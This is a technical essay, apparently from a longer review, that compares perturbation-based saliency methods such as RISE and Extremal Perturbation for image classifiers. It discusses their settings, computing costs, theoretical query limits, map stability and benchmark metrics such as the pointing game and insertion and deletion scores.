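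The two versions of that paper give different objectives for the pointing game, the hybrid in the conference version and preservation in the preprint. The hybrid scores are higher on VGG16, by 0.7 percentage points on the PASCAL VOC photo collection and 1.9 on COCO. On ResNet50, the preservation scores are higher by 2.6 and 0.8 points, respectively. Facebook's *Benchmarking* page repeats the preprint's scores. Other details may have changed between the versions, so we can't tell from these figures which objective is better, but anyone who quotes a score should name the version it came from.

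The code also has a contrastive option, which subtracts the highest raw score among the other classes from the target class's score. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, the plain option searches for the region that most strongly supports "dog". With the contrastive option, the search is for the region that best separates "dog" from the highest-scoring other class.

### From several masks to one map

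An extremal mask is nearly binary, so it doesn't rank the pixels inside the region it selects. Cooper and colleagues criticise the method for this, since a user can't tell whether a dog's nose matters more than its ear if the mask includes both.

Fong and colleagues make a graded map by computing masks at several areas and adding them together. On PASCAL VOC they use 2.5%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the image. A pixel in all four masks gets a value of 4, and one in only the largest gets 1. These values count masks and don't measure a pixel's effect on the score. Each area has its own search, so a pixel can be in the 5% mask but missing from the 10% one.

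More than a thousand pixels may still share the sum's highest value, so Fong and colleagues blur the sum with a Gaussian filter whose standard deviation is 9% of the image's shorter side, or about 20 pixels on a 224-pixel image. The highest point is then usually near the middle of the area where the masks overlap, but the blur, rather than the model's behavior, determines its exact position.

A wide blur that treats everything outside the image as zero also concentrates the map towards the centre (Elliott, 2021), and TorchRay pads its images with zeros in this way. A bias towards the centre helps in the pointing game because photographers tend to put the subject there. According to Facebook's figures, always pointing at the centre scores 69.6% on PASCAL VOC and 27.8% on COCO. Elliott's baseline did best with blurs of about 62 pixels on images at their original size and about 31 to 52 pixels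 on resized ones. At 20 pixels the bias should be smaller, but the smoothing width can still affect the result.

### Does a larger region always score higher?

Masks at several areas also show how the score changes as more of the image becomes visible. Fong and colleagues expected that hiding evidence would only lower the score. For 98.45% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, the score never fell from one area to the next larger one, for all areas below a*. They conclude that networks mostly accumulate evidence steadily.

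The test is easier to pass than it sounds. If it used the six areas listed earlier, a photograph with an a* of 5% or 10% has at most one smaller area, so it can't fail. One with an a* of 20% has a single comparison, between 5% and 10%. Of the 58 examples the supplement labels with their a*, 20 have no comparison and 27 have just one. If the whole collection has similar proportions, the failure rate among photographs that could fail is about 2.4% instead of 1.55%. That is still low, but most photographs are compared only between 5% and 10%, or not at all. Some of the failures may also come from the search, which can find a poor mask at one area and a good one at another.

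The same approach works on channels, the separate grids of activations inside a network. Fong and colleagues applied it to a GoogLeNet layer with 528 channels, using a mask with one value per channel and no smoothness condition. For a photograph of a Leonberger dog, 25 channels were enough to keep the full class score, and for some other images one channel was enough. Averaging the masks over all images of a class also identified channels that respond to particular animals, such as chickadees or African elephants. This version requires access to the layer, not just to the gradients at the input.

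### Which settings remain

According to the abstract of the 2019 paper, the area constraint and the smooth masks "remove all tunable hyper-parameters from the optimization problem". Cooper and colleagues disagree, writing that the method needs many settings, including the learning rate, the number of iterations, the upsampling factor of the mask, and the amounts of blur and jitter. They think these values were chosen by trial and may not suit new models or datasets.

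The table compares the values published for both methods with TorchRay's defaults.

| Setting | Meaningful Perturbation | Extremal Perturbation, as published | TorchRay default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterations | 300 | 1,600 | 800 |
| Learning rate | 0.1 | not stated for image masks | 0.01, fixed in the code |
| Area | depends on λ1 = 0.0001 | 5% to 80% for examples; 2.5%, 5%, 10%, 20% for PASCAL VOC; 1.8%, 2.5%, 5%, 10% for COCO | 10% |
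| Weight of area penalty | none | 300, doubled twice | 300, multiplied by 1.0035 at each iteration |
| Smoothness | λ2 = 0.01, β = 3 | fixed kernel | kernel of 21 pixels |
| Mask grid | one cell per 8 pixels | not stated | one cell per 7 pixels |
| Greatest blur | 10 pixels | not stated | 20 pixels |
| Jitter | small random shifts | not stated | horizontal flips |
| Starting mask | centred circle | everything visible | everything visible |
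| Smoothing of the map | none | 9% of the shorter side | none |

The paper's claim is right about the weights between competing goals. The area replaces λ1 and has a plain meaning, and the kernel replaces λ2 and β. The penalty weight remains but has much less influence than λ1 had. These changes fix the worst fault of Meaningful Perturbation.

Cooper and colleagues are right about nearly everything else. The maximum blur and the kernel width are part of the optimisation problem, since they determine which images the model receives and which masks count as smooth enough. Fong and colleagues also used a separate list of areas for COCO, explaining that its objects are smaller, so they had to adapt a setting to the data. The description "free of hyper-parameters" is therefore too strong, even if it refers only to the problem and not to the program that solves it.

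The learning rate, the number of iterations and the starting mask affect whether the search finds the best mask. In 2017, Fong and Vedaldi tried several starting masks and got the best results from a circle just large enough to suppress the score. A user can compare two choices of these settings by running the search with each, keeping the area, blur and kernel the same. The search that produces the mask with the higher score is better.

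TorchRay complicates this check because its penalty weight grows at every iteration. The weight is about 4,900 after 800 iterations and about 80,000 after 1,600, so doubling the iterations for a more thorough search also makes the final weight 16 times larger. The published schedule ends at 1,200 however long the search runs. To test the effect of more iterations alone, the user has to lower TorchRay's growth rate in the code.

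The blur, the kernel, the objective and the list of areas determine what "best" means, so comparing scores can't show which values are right. A narrower kernel usually allows a higher score, but the gain may come from artefacts. Jitter is another such setting. The documentation describes it as random flipping, but the code flips the image at every second iteration. The mask therefore has to work on the mirrored image too, which may not suit images of text, since mirrored letters look different.

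On a new dataset, the user could start with TorchRay's defaults but request several areas, with the smallest below the size of a typical object, because a single 10% mask doesn't show how the score changes with area. If the smallest area is below about 3% of the image, the user could also reduce the kernel width and the grid step, because the default kernel can't produce a clean region of that size. As with any replacement, the greatest blur could be checked on a completely hidden image. The user should then keep these values for the whole study and report them with the maps. Sarpong and Commey ask for the same in their survey of methods that divide the credit for a prediction among the input features. They argue that all such methods make assumptions and that a map can be interpreted only in light of them.

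### Is it model-agnostic?

Fong and Vedaldi call Meaningful Perturbation model-agnostic and describe the models it explains as black boxes, because it changes only the image, while many rival methods have to modify the network or read its intermediate layers. But they also say the method gets its information by computing the model's gradient, which a user who sees only the outputs can't do.

Cooper and colleagues define model-agnostic methods more strictly, as methods that need only the model's input and output. They list Extremal Perturbation as model-agnostic, although it doesn't meet this definition.

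Extremal Perturbation needs access to gradients, but it works on any network through which the user can backpropagate, with or without convolutional layers. It doesn't work on a model made of decision trees, even if the user has every parameter, because the model's output changes in jumps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

Extremal Perturbation also can't explain a model when the user can see only its outputs, because it needs the model's gradient. The user could in principle estimate the gradient by changing the 1,024 grid values one at a time, but that would take 1,025 queries per iteration, or 820,000 for a search of 800 iterations. That is about 100 times as many as RISE needs with 8,000 masks, so RISE is the practical choice for such a model.

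## Estimating the running time and the number of queries

In both methods, running the model on perturbed images takes most of the time. A user can therefore estimate the total running time by counting those runs and timing a few of them.

### Counting passes through the model

A forward pass computes the model's scores for one image, and a backward pass computes the gradients. RISE needs one forward pass per mask:

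RISE, forward passes per image = N

The same N passes serve every class, whereas Extremal Perturbation runs a separate search for every class and every area:

Extremal Perturbation, forward and backward passes per image = iterations × areas × classes

With the settings in Fong and colleagues' paper, Extremal Perturbation runs 1,600 iterations for each of six areas, or 9,600 forward passes and 9,600 backward passes per class. TorchRay switches off the gradients of the network's weights, which the search doesn't need, so a backward pass should take about as long as a forward pass. The total is equivalent to about 19,200 forward passes, compared with 8,000 for RISE on ResNet50. For five classes in the same photograph, it rises to about 96,000, while RISE still needs 8,000. The hybrid objective doubles the number of passes for Extremal Perturbation, because each iteration runs the model on both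 the region and the rest of the image.

With other settings, Extremal Perturbation can need less computation than RISE. TorchRay's defaults of 800 iterations and one area require the equivalent of 1,600 forward passes, a fifth of what RISE needs.

### Measured times

Cooper and colleagues timed TorchRay's versions of both methods in 2021, on 1,000 random samples with one random class each. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), a paper on a newer attribution method, reports times for both methods on 100 ImageNet images. The table gives the average time per map in seconds.

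| Source | Images | Graphics card | Network | RISE | Extremal Perturbation | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | PASCAL VOC | RTX 2060 | ResNet50 | 23.61 | 53.5 | 0.03 |
| Cooper and colleagues | COCO | RTX 2060 | ResNet50 | 25.87 | 53.4 | 0.03 |
| *Beyond Output Faithfulness* | ImageNet | RTX 3090 | VGG16 | 6.34 | 33.50 | not timed |

The 2021 figures are dated, and even the RTX 3090 went on sale in 2020. The two tests also differ in network and batch size, so the card explains only part of the improvement. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* used the largest batch that each program and the card's memory allowed and averaged its figures over a long run, so a single map may take longer than the average.

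The 2021 time for Extremal Perturbation is surprisingly high. RISE took about 3 milliseconds per mask. If Extremal Perturbation ran with TorchRay's defaults, each of its 800 iterations, with one forward and one backward pass, took 67 milliseconds, over 20 times as long. It may have taken this long because it searched more than one area. Cooper and colleagues say that they used default settings, but elsewhere they attribute its time of over fifty seconds to the published settings for PASCAL VOC and COCO, which use four areas.

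The program also does a lot of work outside the network. For each area and iteration, it computes each mask pixel from 81 weighted grid values, which takes about 5.5 million multiplications for a 224-pixel image, and then sorts the 67,600 mask values. With one area, it sends the graphics card a single image at a time, which leaves much of the card idle.

*Extremal Contours* (2025) reports 6.08 seconds on an RTX 3090 for a method it calls "Smooth Mask". This is probably Extremal Perturbation, whose paper has "smooth masks" in its title. If so, the times from two tests on the same model of card differ by a factor of more than five, and a running time is hard to interpret without the number of iterations and areas.

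*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 methods, including RISE but not Extremal Perturbation, on time per map among other measures. Seven of the eight networks in the benchmark are types of vision transformer, which split an image into patches and process them as a sequence.

A user with another network or card can get a better estimate from a short test than from these tables. The protocol in *Beyond Output Faithfulness* starts with one warm-up image, because the first run is often slow, and waits for the card to finish before reading the clock. If 100 masked images then take 0.4 seconds, 8,000 will take 32 seconds. For Extremal Perturbation, the user can time 20 iterations with the intended list of areas and scale the result to the full number of iterations.

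The same calculation works for multimodal models, which take both text and images. If such a model needs half a second to score a fixed answer to a question about a picture, 8,000 masks take about 67 minutes without batching.

### From one image to a whole study

The PASCAL VOC test set has 4,952 images. With one class per image, the 2021 speeds give

- RISE: 4,952 × 23.61 seconds = about 32 hours
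- Extremal Perturbation: 4,952 × 53.5 seconds = about 74 hours
- Grad-CAM: 4,952 × 0.03 seconds = about two and a half minutes

At the speeds in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, RISE would take about 9 hours and Extremal Perturbation about 46 hours. Making maps for two classes per image doubles the time for Extremal Perturbation but hardly changes the time for RISE. At the 2021 speeds, the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take about 14 days with RISE and 31 days with Extremal Perturbation.

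Choosing the settings adds to the running time. Three values for each of three settings make 27 combinations, and repeating each with three random seeds makes 81 runs per image. At the 2021 speeds, 81 runs take 32 minutes with RISE and 72 minutes with Extremal Perturbation. The 20 images suggested earlier for choosing settings would take about 11 hours with RISE and 24 hours with Extremal Perturbation.

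A user can avoid many of these runs, because in RISE the first 1,000 masks of an 8,000-mask run are also a valid 1,000-mask run. For example, a user might compare 1,000, 4,000 and 8,000 masks for each combination of three grids and three keep probabilities, using three seeds. Separate runs would take 351,000 queries per image, but doing only the 8,000-mask runs and taking the smaller sets from them would take 216,000.

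TorchRay's search for Extremal Perturbation does not need to be repeated with new seeds. The starting mask and the flips are fixed, so the three runs would return the same mask, apart from small rounding differences on the GPU. Using one seed instead of three leaves 27 runs, which take 24 minutes per image.

### What makes a run slower or faster

Doubling the width and height of an image makes each forward pass of a convolutional network take about four times as long. If the user keeps the cells 32 pixels wide to gain detail, RISE also needs at least four times as many masks, so the total running time rises at least sixteenfold. Some vision transformers compare every patch with every other, so four times as many patches require 16 times as many comparisons per forward pass.

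This problem is extreme in pathology, because a scan of a whole tissue slide is far larger than a photograph. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) suggests coarser versions of RISE as a compromise between accuracy and running time. The compromise works worst for small features such as single cells.

With a paid or rate-limited interface, the number of queries matters more than the speed of the model. At 60 requests a minute, 8,000 masks take 2 hours and 13 minutes. If each request costs a tenth of a cent, one map costs $8, and maps for the whole PASCAL VOC test set cost about $40,000.

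On the user's own hardware, the simplest way to save time is to use larger batches. Facebook's RISE code processes 32 masked images at a time by default, although its documentation gives the default as 128. Larger batches help until the GPU is fully used or runs out of memory.

Splitting the work across eight machines like the one in the 2021 test would also cut RISE's running time from 32 hours to about four. With Extremal Perturbation, several machines can divide up the images, classes or areas, but they cannot split an individual search. TorchRay's function accepts one image and one class per call, so batching several images requires changing the code.

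Reusing masks across images saves only the time needed to generate them, because the model still has to run on every masked image. Facebook's code accepts a set of ready-made masks. Storing 8,000 masks at 224 by 224 pixels takes 1.6 gigabytes, but storing the small grids and offsets used to generate them takes almost no space.

Reusing masks also adds some of the same noise to every map. A pixel that happens to be visible in too many masks looks slightly too important in every image, and averaging maps over the dataset doesn't remove the error. Using different masks for each image avoids this shared error. In Facebook's code, this means setting a new seed for each image.

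### When to stop

Most users fix the number of masks before they start. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), for example, uses 4,000 for every network it compares. The number of masks needed depends on how much the score varies from mask to mask and on how much important and unimportant pixels differ in saliency. Both depend on the image and the model, and the user can learn them only by making queries. A fixed number therefore wastes queries on images that need fewer masks and leaves noise in the maps of images that need more.

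The standard error of the gap between two pixels, described earlier, gives a rule for stopping:

1. Run 1,000 masks. Pick the highest pixel in the map and a pixel with a typical background value.
2. Run further batches of 500. After each batch, compute the gap between the two pixels and its standard error from the new masks only.
3. Stop when the gap is more than three times its standard error.
4. If this hasn't happened after 10,000 masks in total, stop anyway and report that the difference is unresolved.

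The first 1,000 masks are used in the finished map but not in the test. The highest pixel in a noisy map ranks first partly by chance, so testing it on the masks used to select it would make the gap look too large.

If the true gap is 0.03 and a single mask's contribution to it has a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error falls to 0.01 after 2,500 test masks, so the rule will typically stop the sampling after about 3,500 masks in all. Checking repeatedly raises the risk of a false result, but the risk is small here. If the two pixels are equally important, each check has about a 0.13% probability of passing, so the probability that at least one of the 18 possible checks passes is at most 2.4%.

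The rule covers one pair of pixels and one class. A user who also wants to know whether a second object stands out from the background should test that gap too, and continue until both tests pass. Stopping at the first success tends to make the measured gap slightly too large, so the rule is better for deciding when a map is usable than for estimating the gap.

Extremal Perturbation needs a different rule, because its error comes from an unfinished search. The program in *Extremal Contours* optimises the outline of a region and stops when its objective levels off, which took about 1,000 iterations in a test on 10 images. TorchRay always runs the full number of iterations, but it returns the score and the area penalty from each one. A user can plot the score for a few trial images and choose a number of iterations after which both the score and the mask's area have settled. The sum of the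 score and the penalty is less useful, because the penalty's weight keeps growing.

### A theoretical limit on the number of queries

In *The Query Channel*, Karakaya and Ercetin (2026) ask whether there is a minimum number of queries that every method needs to find the right explanation. They treat the explanation as a message that the user tries to read through a noisy channel, with each query delivering a limited amount of information.

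Their model divides the image into d regions, each of which a mask either shows or hides, and the output is

output = sum of the weights of the visible regions + noise

Only k of the weights differ from zero, and the user wants to know which. The number of possible answers is the number of ways to choose k regions out of d, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is the information needed, in bits. If the noise follows a normal distribution, one query delivers at most

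C = ½ × log2(1 + signal variance / noise variance)

Here the signal variance measures how much the output for the most informative mask would differ between the possible explanations. The number of queries T must then satisfy

T > log2(number of possible answers) / C

If four cells matter in a 7 by 7 grid, there are 211,876 possible sets of four, and identifying the right one takes 17.7 bits. When the signal and the noise have equal variance, each query provides at most half a bit, so the user needs at least 36 queries. If the signal variance is only 1% of the noise variance, the minimum rises to about 2,500 queries. Halving the cell width means finding 16 cells among 196, which takes about 77 bits and, with equal variances, at least 154 queries.

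These figures are for finding which cells matter. Estimating all the weights takes more information, roughly d × log2(B/δ) bits for d weights between −B and B measured to a precision of δ. For 49 cells and a precision of a tenth of B, this is 163 bits, or at least 326 queries at half a bit per query.

Karakaya and Ercetin prove that when an explanation requires more bits per query than the channel can deliver, the probability of a wrong answer approaches 1 as the problem grows, no matter how the user analyses the outputs. They also show that when it requires fewer, an exhaustive search through all possible answers succeeds with probability approaching 1.

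In a test on simulated data with 12 regions, two of which mattered, the exhaustive search began to succeed when the number of queries was close to the predicted limit. Lasso, the sparse regression associated with LIME, needed more queries, and ordinary least squares, which resembles the regression in KernelSHAP, needed the most.

A second experiment used a photograph of an astronaut and, in place of a real model, a function that summed the brightness inside a rectangle around the face and added noise. With 300 queries, regression recovered the face well when the image had far fewer than 150 regions, but the result deteriorated quickly as the number of regions approached 300. This supports the theory less than it seems to, because a regression with as many unknowns as measurements is unreliable anyway. The failure may therefore come from the regression and not from a limit that applies to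 every method.

A third experiment had no noise but included interactions between pairs of regions. When the interactions were as strong as the regions' separate effects, both regressions still made mistakes even with a strong signal. This matters for real networks because one feature often affects the output only when another is present.

Karakaya and Ercetin did not test RISE and left other perturbation methods to future work. RISE fits part of their model, since it queries a network with random masks and its 7 by 7 grid has 49 regions. The random shifts and soft edges of its masks don't fit, because they change the regions from one mask to the next.

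The assumption about noise is a bigger obstacle. An ordinary image classifier always returns the same score for the same masked image, so the "noise" is mostly the part of its behaviour that a sum of weights can't describe. Karakaya and Ercetin treat this part as normally distributed and note that this is the worst case for the channel. A real network may therefore give more information per query than their formula allows, and fewer queries could be enough. Their proof also wrongly drops a positive term from an upper limit. This error doesn't affect RISE, because the term is zero when the masks don't depend on the unknown answer.

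Even where the limit holds, RISE will usually need more queries than the minimum, because averaging is not the most efficient way to use the outputs. Suppose there are four important cells and the score is exactly the fraction of them that is visible. A mask that shows half the grid then gives about 2 bits of information, so identifying the four cells takes at least nine such queries. Averaging needs about 36 masks before an important cell stands three standard errors above the background, as calculated in the section on RISE's settings.

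The formula is more useful for choosing the grid in RISE than for setting the number of masks. A user can't calculate that number in advance because the signal variance, the noise variance and k are still unknown. With a fixed number of queries available, the user can roughly estimate these values from a first batch and compare the minimum number of queries for two cell sizes. If the finer grid needs more queries than are available even under these favourable assumptions, the coarser one is the safer choice.

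## Testing whether a map is stable and accurate

Even with many queries, a saliency map can change when the user repeats the run or slightly alters a setting. It can also come out the same every time and still misdescribe the model. The benchmark scores in the RISE and Extremal Perturbation papers mostly measure accuracy. Some of the best evidence about stability comes from a study of related methods.

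### Changing one setting at a time

*SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) measures how much saliency maps depend on settings that users pick by habit or by trial. It tests maps that explain the predictions of four classifiers on 1,735 ImageNet photographs. The classifiers are GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and a robust version of each, trained to give the same prediction despite small, deliberately misleading changes to the pixels. This training lowers accuracy: the robust ResNet-50 classifies 56% of ImageNet validation images correctly, against 76% for the ordinary one. All four networks classify all 1,735 photographs correctly, so the study leaves out misclassifications, which are often what people most want to explain.

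For each method, they started from a reference map, changed one setting and measured how similar the new map was. One of their measures, Spearman's rank correlation, compares how the two maps rank the pixels. It is 1 when the rankings are the same, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. If one map ranks four pixels 1, 2, 3, 4 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4, the correlation is 0.8. They also used structural similarity (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two maps window by window and equals 1 when the maps are identical.

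Of the methods Bansal and colleagues tested, Meaningful Perturbation is the most similar to Extremal Perturbation. They ran it with blur radii of 5, 10 and 30 pixels, iteration counts of 10, 150, 300 and 450, and five random starting masks. With more blur, the maps for ResNet-50 broke up into scattered specks, while those for the robust ResNet-50 became smoother and more compact. The iteration count mattered because the ResNet-50 mask kept changing. On a photograph of a studio couch, it was noisy at iteration 319, clean at 379 and noisy again at 449. The robust network's mask settled after about 10 iterations.

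To rank the settings, they averaged the insertion score over all the photographs for each value of a setting and took the standard deviation of those averages. Changing the blur radius varied the average 16.6 times as much as changing the random seed did, and changing the iteration count varied it 74 times as much. Both ratios depend on the ranges they chose. On an ordinary network, a search has made little progress after 10 iterations, so leaving out that value would probably make the 74 much smaller.

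One test of occlusion used a tennis ball drawn on a black 224-pixel image, 19 pixels wide in one version and 84 in the other. Patches of 5 to 53 pixels were slid across each image. On the large ball, patches of up to 29 pixels gave blank maps because they hid too little to change the score. On the small ball, the highlighted area grew with the patch size and became larger than the ball.

LIME masks random sets of superpixels, which are irregular patches of similar colour, so its maps change with the random seed. Changing the number of superpixels made its average insertion score vary 130.5 times as much as changing the seed did.

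The next table shows how the scores of individual photographs varied with the setting on the ordinary ResNet-50. The figure after ± is the standard deviation of each photograph's score across settings, averaged over the photographs.

| Setting varied | SSIM | Insertion score | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, random seed | 0.56 | 0.722 ± 0.042 | 0.180 ± 0.028 |
| Meaningful Perturbation, random seed | 0.72 | 0.618 ± 0.056 | 0.206 ± 0.052 |
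| Occlusion, patches of 52 to 54 pixels | 0.96 | 0.596 ± 0.023 | 0.258 ± 0.017 |
| Occlusion, patches of 5 to 53 pixels | 0.82 | 0.485 ± 0.149 | 0.234 ± 0.089 |

Occlusion maps made with very different patches are more similar by SSIM than LIME maps that differ only in the random seed, yet the occlusion maps' insertion scores vary over three times as much. A likely reason for the higher SSIM similarity is that small patches often produce nearly blank maps, which score as similar on SSIM.

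Even a one-pixel change in the patch had an effect. The maps were almost identical, but the error in locating the annotated object varied by 0.12 on average, a quarter of its mean of 0.46. (The text of the paper says about 10% of the mean, which doesn't match its own table.)

Stability also depends on the model. Across four of the settings and three accuracy measures, scores varied 2.4 times less for the robust networks than for the ordinary ones. The robust networks also produced steadier maps with the gradient-based methods, but not consistently with occlusion or LIME. Bansal and colleagues suggest that robust training protects against small changes to pixels but not against masking whole patches. RISE also masks whole patches, so robust training may not steady its maps either.

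### Why an average can look steady

In the comparison of dataset averages, the seed seems almost harmless. On a single photograph, it changed Meaningful Perturbation's insertion score by about 0.056. Both results are correct, because random errors cancel out in an average. If every photograph's score moves independently by 0.056, the average over 1,735 photographs moves by only

0.056 / √1,735 = 0.0013

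A wider blur or an early stop is more likely to push many scores in the same direction, which shifts the average. The factors of 16.6 and 74 are therefore useful for comparing benchmark results, but they understate how much the seed matters for a single map.

The same arithmetic applies to RISE. Petsiuk and colleagues report a deletion score of 0.1076 ± 0.0005 on ResNet50, where 0.0005 is the standard deviation of the dataset average over three runs. Averaging over 50,000 photographs shrinks independent errors by a factor of about 224, so the score for a single photograph could vary between runs by about 0.11, as much as the average score itself.

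The true variation is probably far smaller. If the errors were independent, averaging would reduce Sakowicz's figure of 0.016 for the insertion score to 0.00007, but the published spread is 0.0006, over eight times as large. The larger spread could arise if each run reused one set of masks for every photograph.

### What carries over to RISE and Extremal Perturbation

Bansal and colleagues tested neither Extremal Perturbation nor RISE, so their numbers don't apply to these methods, but some of the causes of instability they found do. Like Meaningful Perturbation, Extremal Perturbation needs a maximum blur and a stopping point for its gradient search. TorchRay's fixed starting mask makes the result reproducible, but a different starting mask might lead to a different region.

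RISE uses random masks, as LIME does, and its cells are comparable to occlusion's patches. It should depend less on the random seed than LIME did in the study, because it normally uses 4,000 or 8,000 masks and LIME used at most 1,000 samples. RISE shouldn't produce the blank maps, because each mask hides about half the picture at once. It does produce the swollen highlights, because a blob in its map is about as wide as a cell, however small the object is.

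Sakowicz also tested RISE's grid directly, and Brunke and colleagues tested its fill. Both found that a single setting can change the result considerably.

### The benchmark scores

Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with three other methods on the ImageNet validation set. A lower deletion score and a higher insertion score are better.

| Method | ResNet50, deletion | ResNet50, insertion | VGG16, deletion | VGG16, insertion |
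|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.1076 ± 0.0005 | 0.7267 ± 0.0006 | 0.0980 ± 0.0025 | 0.6663 ± 0.0014 |
| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.6940 | 0.1014 | 0.6167 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.6766 | 0.1087 | 0.6149 |
| Occlusion | 0.1421 | 0.6618 | 0.1158 | 0.5917 |

RISE has the best score in every column, although its lead over LIME on the deletion metric with VGG16 is only slightly larger than its variation between runs. LIME used 1,000 samples, far fewer than the number of masks RISE used, so part of the lead may come from RISE's extra queries.

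The Extremal Perturbation paper reports no insertion or deletion scores. Cooper and colleagues measured them later, using ResNet50 and 1,000 random samples from the PASCAL VOC and COCO datasets. The plain gradient in the table is the derivative of the network's output score with respect to each pixel, which is the simplest gradient map.

| Method | VOC, deletion | VOC, insertion | COCO, deletion | COCO, insertion |
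|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Plain gradient | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.62 |

Extremal Perturbation does about as badly as the plain gradient, which takes a single backward pass. This is partly because the test doesn't suit the method. Both scores depend on the order of all the pixels, and a nearly binary mask gives little information about the order inside or outside its region. A preservation mask's region also only has to be sufficient to keep the class score high. In the goldfish example, a mask around one fish is a correct answer, but deleting that fish leaves the score at 1. A fairer test of a 10% mask would use only the insertion curve's value at 10%.

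In the pointing game, the ranking of the two methods depends on which paper the scores come from. The next table gives the percentage of hits. Fong and colleagues used TorchRay to produce every row except the first.

| Method and source | VOC, VGG16 | VOC, ResNet50 | COCO, VGG16 | COCO, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues | 87.3 | 88.9 | 50.7 | 55.6 |
| RISE, Fong and colleagues | 86.9 | 86.4 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
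| Extremal Perturbation, Fong and colleagues | 88.0 | 88.9 | 51.5 | 56.5 |
| Grad-CAM, Fong and colleagues | 86.6 | 90.4 | 54.2 | 57.3 |

On VOC with ResNet50, RISE scores 88.94 in its own paper and 86.4 in TorchRay. The 2.5-point gap is about four times the variation between runs that Petsiuk and colleagues report, so chance probably doesn't explain it. TorchRay's RISE passes raw scores through a sigmoid instead of a softmax, and Fong and colleagues converted the networks from another software framework. Either change could contribute to the gap, but neither paper isolates the cause.

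Extremal Perturbation has a similar gap, 88.9 in the preprint against 86.3 in the table that Cooper and colleagues published. They took the accuracy figures for other methods from earlier publications, so this gap doesn't come from a difference between programs. Their 86.3 for VOC and 55.7 for COCO match the scores in the conference version of Fong and colleagues' paper, which used the hybrid objective.

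Taking each method's score from its own paper therefore gives a tie on VOC with ResNet50. Extremal Perturbation leads by 2.5 points in TorchRay, and RISE leads by 2.6 in Cooper and colleagues' table. The TorchRay comparison is the most reliable of the three because both methods ran in one framework on the same networks, although the inventors of one of them ran it. Even there, Extremal Perturbation has no lead on the difficult images, scoring 78.7 to RISE's 78.8. Grad-CAM beats both methods in three of the four columns with a tiny fraction of the computation.

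### What the pointing game rewards

The pointing game scores a map by its agreement with people, so a faithful map can score badly, as Cooper and colleagues' fridge and microwave example shows. Sarpong and Commey describe the fault as confusing plausibility (how well a map matches human annotation) with faithfulness (how well it matches the model's behaviour). A map could cover the annotated object perfectly while the model relied on something outside it.

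The full VOC set is also an easy test, because always pointing at the centre of the image scores well on it. Doing so scores only 42.4% on the difficult images, so those images are much more useful for telling accurate maps from ones that score well by luck.

Defenders of the pointing game can argue that a good classifier mostly relies on the object. Cooper and colleagues consider the test a reasonable proxy for a well-trained model, and Petsiuk and colleagues expect a good explanation to score highly if the model has learned to rely on objects. The test works as a rough check on a method, but not for someone debugging a model, who is still trying to find out whether the model relies on the object.

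A better version of the test checks the map against a cue that researchers planted themselves. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol for text classifiers in which researchers add known shortcut words to the training data, confirm that the trained model uses them, and check whether the map ranks those words near the top. For images, researchers could stamp a small coloured square on every training picture of one class. If removing the square from a test picture then sharply lowers the score for that class, a good map must highlight the square. The test requires training a model for the purpose, and a method that finds a bright square may still miss a subtler cue.

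### What insertion and deletion reward

The insertion and deletion scores don't rely on human judgment, but they depend on what replaces the missing pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues report that every method they tried scored higher when insertion started from a blurred picture than from a plain canvas. Bansal and colleagues say their insertion test starts from a blank image, so the two papers' figures aren't comparable.

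The deletion and insertion scores also resemble what perturbation methods already compute, which is a more awkward problem. RISE records the model's output with some pixels darkened, as the deletion test does. Extremal Perturbation is even closer to the insertion test. Its preservation search looks for the region of a given area that gives the highest model score when the rest of the image is blurred, and the insertion curve at that area is the model's score for such an image. For this reason, Cooper and colleagues expect perturbation methods to do well on these tests.

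One can defend this overlap between method and test. If a map is meant to show which pixels raise the score when they are visible, then showing the model those pixels is the right test, and a map that fails it is wrong by its own definition. I find this convincing as a check on whether a method finds the pixels it is meant to find, but it can't settle whether finding them is the right goal. If a perturbation method beats Grad-CAM on these scores, that is therefore only weak evidence that it explains the model better.

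The partly hidden pictures in these tests also look unlike anything in the training data. *DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) measured how much this can matter. It took pairs of photographs showing the same object on different backgrounds, uncovered both gradually, and recorded how far the model's scores for the two differed along the way. Changing only the way the pictures were uncovered increased the total difference by nearly 80%. The part of that total that agreed with the difference between the fully visible pictures barely changed, while the part from pairs that hardly differed once fully visible more than quadrupled. *DECAF* did not test insertion or deletion curves, but those also consist mostly of scores on partly hidden pictures.

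One response is ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), in which researchers remove the pixels ranked most important from every picture, train a new model on the result and check whether its accuracy falls further than after random removal. Pictures with holes are no longer unfamiliar input, because the new model was trained on them. Sarpong and Commey consider this one of the more defensible tests but note that it takes a great deal of computation. Even before retraining, it requires a map for every training picture. ROAR also measures what a new model can learn from the remaining pixels, which may differ from what the original model used. For example, if one of two goldfish is removed from every picture, the new model can still learn from the other.

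Insertion, deletion and the pointing game ignore the size of the values in a map, but infidelity, which Sarpong and Commey attribute to Yeh and colleagues, takes it into account. It sums the map's values over the hidden part, compares the sum with the actual fall in the score, and averages the squared error over many perturbations. The two four-cell models from the section on computing a RISE map illustrate the difference. Both have the same debiased map, 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B.

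| Hidden | Fall predicted by the map | Actual fall, first model | Actual fall, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| A and B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

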